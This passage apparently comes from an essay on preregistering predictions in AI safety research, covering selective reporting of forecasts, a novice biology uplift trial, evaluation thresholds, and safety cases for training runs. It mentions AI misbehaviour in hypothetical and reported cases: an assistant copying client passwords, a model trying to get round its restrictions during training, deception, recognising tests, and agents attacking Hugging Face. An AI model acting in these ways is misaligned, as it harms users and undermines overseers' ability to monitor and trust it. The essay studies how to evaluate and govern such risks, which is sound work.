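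An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 40 teams collect forecasts from outside experts, and the results contradict the forecasts in 10 cases. Eight of those teams publicise the forecasts, because the contradiction makes their finding look striking, but only 3 of the other 30 do. The public then hears of 11 cases, and the experts were wrong in 8 of them (73%), compared with 10 of all 40 (25%).

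Selection can begin even earlier, because a team is more likely to ask for forecasts when its own result has surprised it. Selection has the opposite effect when developers forecast their own results. OpenAI had good reason to publish a prediction that came true and to illustrate it with a group of problems on which the prediction was very accurate. A company whose prediction had failed might never have mentioned it.

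This selection makes a single publicised forecast weaker evidence of how surprising a result is. The forecast is still useful, since the METR developers did expect to save time, but a reviewer should ask how it came to be in the paper, just as she would ask how many prompts the team had tried. Large collections like Chen and colleagues' are less exposed to the problem because they score thousands of questions together, including the dull ones. A team with a single result can protect itself by registering the survey before sending it out, with the list of outcomes, the scale, the number of people invited and a promise to publish the ratings whatever they are. Betley and colleagues could have done this even after seeing what their model said about Hitler, because they did not yet know how other researchers would respond to the survey.

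## Stated predictions in the review of hazardous findings

Even a fully registered survey would have shown only how unexpected emergent misalignment was. Anyone reviewing a hazardous finding also has to judge how much harm it could do, in this case through a misaligned model.

### Surprise and danger

Suppose a team is about to test an office assistant built on a language model, and writes down how likely it thinks four behaviours are. All four then occur:

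| Behaviour | Probability stated beforehand | Surprise | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes convincing scam emails when told to | 95% | 0.07 bits | Yes |
| Copies a client's passwords into a file nobody asked for | 2% | 5.6 bits | Yes |
| Adds up invoices correctly | 95% | 0.07 bits | No |
| Replies in Welsh to an English question about Cardiff | 2% | 5.6 bits | No |

A reviewer can use the team's forecast to judge how far to revise her beliefs about the model. But the severity of the harm depends on what the model can do, to whom and how often, so just as many people would fall for the scam emails if nobody had predicted them.

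The decision to restrict a model or a method should therefore depend on danger. The scam emails call for a safeguard even though everyone saw them coming, and the forecast makes it harder to excuse a team that had none ready. (A company that fears lawsuits may for this reason prefer not to record that it expects harm.)

Surprise is more useful for deciding what to replicate, because unexpected results are more often mistakes. Suppose the test detects a real behaviour 80% of the time and wrongly reports an absent one 5% of the time. After a positive result, the scam-writing ability is 99.7% likely to be real, but the password copying is only 25% likely to be. If an independent team repeats the test and gets the same result, the probability that the password copying is real rises to 84%.

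Deciding whether to warn people requires estimates of both the severity of the harm and the probability that the finding is real, since the expected harm is the product of the two. A 25% chance that an assistant leaks passwords is probably enough to justify privately warning the firms already using it, before anyone has replicated the result.

Frankel and Kasy's publication rule favours results that would change what readers do, and surprising results are more likely to do so. But the harm from publishing a hazardous finding includes any help it gives to attackers. When in doubt, reviewers should usually restrict first and publish later, because they can lift a temporary restriction if the finding turns out to be wrong, but nobody can take back a published method.

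### A laboratory trial with novices

The trial of novices in a biology laboratory, described earlier, is a useful real case because its planned result, unplanned result and two sets of predictions do not all agree. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the novices, most of them undergraduates, worked without instruction for eight weeks, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus. One group could use language models that lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

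The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with language models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

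Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability of any benefit.

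Selective reporting of hazardous findings can exaggerate the danger or hide it. Here, a writer could try to reassure the public by quoting only the first result, or to alarm it by quoting only the second. The result for participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions was even more quotable. In that group, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

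Hong and colleagues state that they registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began, and registered a full analysis plan after the start but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had used which tools. If the entries match the paper, nobody chose the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% because of its result. The pooled estimate of 1.42 lacks this protection, because they decided to pool the tasks only after the planned test had turned out to be uninformative. The estimate isn't arbitrary, since they used a standard statistical check to choose among four versions of their model, and the other versions gave broadly similar results. It is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial, and as a rough guide until someone does.

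Hong and colleagues also changed their plan, replacing the registered statistical test with one better suited to small counts. After the participants had finished, they lowered the pass mark for one of the central tasks to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. A change this late would normally look suspicious, but the people who made the decision did not know who had used language models. They could make success more common overall but could not favour either group, so the blinding protects the result better than the registration date does.

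### What the forecasts add to the trial

To decide how many participants they needed, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group would complete the central tasks. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the language model group. Four of the 77 people with language models finished. If the survey's prediction had been right, about 21 would have, and the chance of four or fewer would have been below one in a million. The internet group's result, five of 76, was much less surprising, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer about 9% of the time.

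The results only partly support the conclusion that the experts greatly exaggerated how much language models help. The experts had forecast a rise of 15 percentage points, but the observed change was a fall of 1.4 points, with an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 10 to a rise of 7, which rules out the forecast rise. As a ratio, however, they had forecast that language models would multiply success by 2.25. This is well inside the interval for the main result, and just inside the pooled analysis's interval for the three central tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The trial could not have settled whether the forecast ratio was right, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

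Readers who shared the experts' forecast should therefore become much less confident that novices using mid-2025 models would often have completed this work. They should revise their estimate of how much the models multiply a novice's chances by less. That multiplier will matter more if longer training or better tools raise novices' baseline success rate.

None of this measures the danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so completing them falls far short of carrying out a real project. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. Low completion rates do not reduce the damage a rare success could do, and a reviewer needs other evidence to estimate that damage.

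### Thresholds set before an evaluation

Most tests of dangerous abilities are sets of questions, not randomised trials, and the company that made the model both runs the test and interprets the results. It can therefore see the score before deciding what would count as dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would expose this practice. The standard has 28 criteria for company reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each.

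One criterion covers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the company chose those ranges before or after running the test. In the sample answer, a company has registered with an outside body that a score below 60%, the average for undergraduates in science and technology, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails them would probably fail at both. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further tests.

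Such a threshold commits a company to an interpretation of the result but does not predict the result. Companies that expected 40% and 85% could both choose 60%, so a reviewer would not learn which of them had understood its model. McCaslin and colleagues also ask that reports include a prediction of performance in the near future, a statement of what would falsify the conclusions, and whether this was registered beforehand. These items are closer to stated predictions, though the first concerns future performance rather than the score in the report.

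Under the standard, companies should disclose their choices but need not commit to them in advance. A company can get full marks on the threshold criterion even if it chose its ranges after seeing the score, provided it says so. It can also get full marks without giving any ranges if it declares that the test was not central to its safety assessment, and the criterion does not require it to decide this before seeing the score. McCaslin and colleagues state that they grade only the reporting and that a badly flawed evaluation can comply.

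The company also has to specify which score it will compare with the threshold. Elsewhere in the standard, the sample results for a fictional model give an average score of 47.3% and a best run of 68.8%. With extra software around the model, more computing power and the best of five answers, the average is 63.7%. The first figure is below a 60% threshold and the other two are above it, so a company that had fixed only the threshold could still decide whether to clear the model by choosing which figure to use.

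*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argues more broadly that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. In the 60% example, the important assumption is that the test is easier than real laboratory work. If this is false, a low score does not rule out the danger, even if the company registered the threshold early.

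In at least one study, OpenAI went beyond thresholds and predicted rates of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how the researchers took real, anonymised conversations with an older model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and used the counts to estimate how common each would be after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the estimates before seeing any data from real use.

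When a rate changed significantly from one model to the next, the study's method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. But the researchers analysed three of the study's four models after the real rates were known, so the 92% appears to only partly reflect predictions made in advance. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI for both the estimates and the data used to check them.

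A predicted rate is more useful for judging danger than most forecasts because a reviewer can multiply it by the amount of use to estimate the number of harmful cases. If a model gives harmful advice in one conversation in 100,000 and people hold 100 million conversations with it, about 1,000 of those conversations will contain harmful advice, whether or not anyone predicted the rate.

### Predictions before a large training run

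Testing a model after it is finished may be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a company can endanger the public with a model it never releases. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue its own goals during training. Switching off a public service stops outsiders from misusing the model through it, but somebody can still steal the model as long as it exists. METR therefore recommends that companies forecast what their future models will be able to do and avoid building any that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, METR says, companies should test a model for dangerous abilities before many employees use it.

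One of these risks became more concrete in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In the meantime, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. These smaller runs resembled pilots for a full experiment, except that here the full run could itself cause harm.

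On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any such run on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deployment to development, including training. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

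The guidelines cover monitoring, containment and training methods. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include limits that would block progress if a model recognises too often that it is being tested, and write-once storage so that nobody can later edit the records of what agents do. The newspaper's summary doesn't mention numerical forecasts, but the same storage could hold a forecast and prevent anyone from changing its date.

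If a team stated a forecast as well as a safety limit, reviewers could have reason to pause an experiment before it reached the limit. Suppose that in small runs a model tries to get round its restrictions in 0.2% of tasks. The team predicts 0.5% for the large run and promises to stop at 5%. Early in the large run, the rate reaches 3%. This is below the limit but six times the forecast, so the small runs are evidently a poor guide to the large one, and the team no longer has good grounds for expecting the rate to stay under 5%.

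A team could avoid such surprises by forecasting 4% from the start. But the reviewers would see that figure before the run, and could ask why the team wanted to train a model it expected to come so close to the limit.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's safety advisers may take part in these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This process is a check on the teams that train the models, but outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI expected if only OpenAI sees the forecast.

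### What a public prediction can give away

The main objection to publishing predictions is that they can help people who want to do harm. Strangers can learn from a plan which experiment a capable team considers worth running. They can also learn from a prediction that the team expects it to work, and how well, and a pilot result gives them evidence that it does.

This objection is strong mainly when the method itself is hazardous, such as a new way of removing a model's safeguards. The forecasts of 12% and 27% for the laboratory trial would not have helped anyone do the laboratory work. A company that predicts its model will score 70% on a published test reveals little that an attacker could use.

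In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher adds that if a registry left out all the dangerous research, a novice could look for the gaps and work out what was missing. Scher thinks this argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

Scher also worries that a team's silence after registering a study may reveal too much to outsiders. Silence reveals more when a registry reduces selective reporting, because fewer of the unpublished studies are failures. Suppose outsiders think a dangerous technique has a 20% chance of working, and that a team would withhold 90% of successes. If teams also leave 30% of failed experiments unpublished, silence raises the outsiders' estimate from 20% to 43%. If a registry has led teams to publish 95% of their failures, silence raises it to 82%.

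A registry could make withdrawals less revealing by using the same notice for every withdrawn study. This would help only if teams often withdrew studies for ordinary reasons, such as running out of money. Scher's other worry, that registration might force researchers to publish something dangerous, is easier to address, because a journal can promise to publish any result without requiring them to submit it. The public entry should not mention an exception for dangerous results, though, or readers will take a missing paper as a sign that the study found something dangerous.

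### Sealed predictions

The simplest remedy is to file the prediction confidentially. McCaslin and colleagues suggest letting a company leave sensitive details out of an evaluation report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. The third party could hold predictions in the same way. It could also say how many predictions the company had filed for the experiment, which would stop the company from filing five and revealing only the one that came true.

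Readers would have to trust the third party's competence and independence, and a collection of dangerous plans would tempt thieves. An ordinary private registry entry may not be a good substitute, because OSF's embargo could end while the plan is still dangerous.

A team that doesn't want to trust anyone with its prediction can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but even a slight change produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to create another file that produces the same string. The team writes its prediction and publishes the hash before the experiment, then releases the file afterward. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

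An outsider could guess a short prediction from its hash. If the file contained only "The rise will be 8 points", they could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and releasing the string with the prediction.

Hashing does not solve the problem of multiple predictions. The hypothetical team could post three hashes in different places, one for each band of outcomes, and reveal only the prediction that came true. To rule this out, it would have to register a single hash for each study in a place where readers would look. Neither a hash nor a public registration can show that the team had not already run the experiment. If the prediction remains too dangerous to release, the public can never check it. The team could show the file to a few reviewers, but it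 would then be relying on trusted people again.

Hong and colleagues used a related safeguard to stop anyone from repeating a random assignment until it gave a convenient split. They registered in advance which outputs of a public source of random numbers would assign participants to groups. They could publish this choice from the start because it did not help anyone predict the numbers, whereas a hazardous prediction cannot safely be made public that early.

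The remaining option is to delay publication until the prediction is less dangerous. METR compares disclosing dangerous AI abilities to disclosing newly discovered software flaws, which researchers do not have to announce immediately. A software company can usually repair a flaw, after which publishing the details does much less harm. The comparison is less helpful for a method that works on models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall every copy and there may be no repair.

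A delay without a fixed end could also become permanent, especially if the prediction turned out to be embarrassing. A team should set a review date, and someone outside the team should decide whether to extend it. Even a justified delay takes away the benefit of an early public entry.

For the few studies whose methods are dangerous, filing the prediction confidentially with a third party seems better than publishing only a hash of it, because the third party can read the prediction, count the filings and judge when to release them. The team can also publish a hash, so that others can check that the file hasn't changed without trusting the third party.

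### Reviewing a hazardous plan early

Biologists have discussed this problem for longer. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink warn that openly shared data, code and methods could make dangerous research easier to misuse. They add that scientists increasingly post papers online before any journal can check them for such risks. They see preregistration as an opportunity because it produces a written plan at the start of a project, when a reviewer can still assess the risk and ask for changes.

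Under this proposal, a safety reviewer could use a plan that nobody else has read, which would address Scher's concern about the plan informing attackers. Søgaard and colleagues suggest combining registration with ethics review, which would fit this arrangement if the entries for hazardous studies stayed confidential.

The laboratory trial came close to this in practice. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security on the trial's design. The board later assessed the ethical risks of publishing the paper and authorised its publication. Such a board could also have kept the forecasts sealed if they had been sensitive. The trial's board was not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders, including an industry body for AI companies, each had a representative on it.
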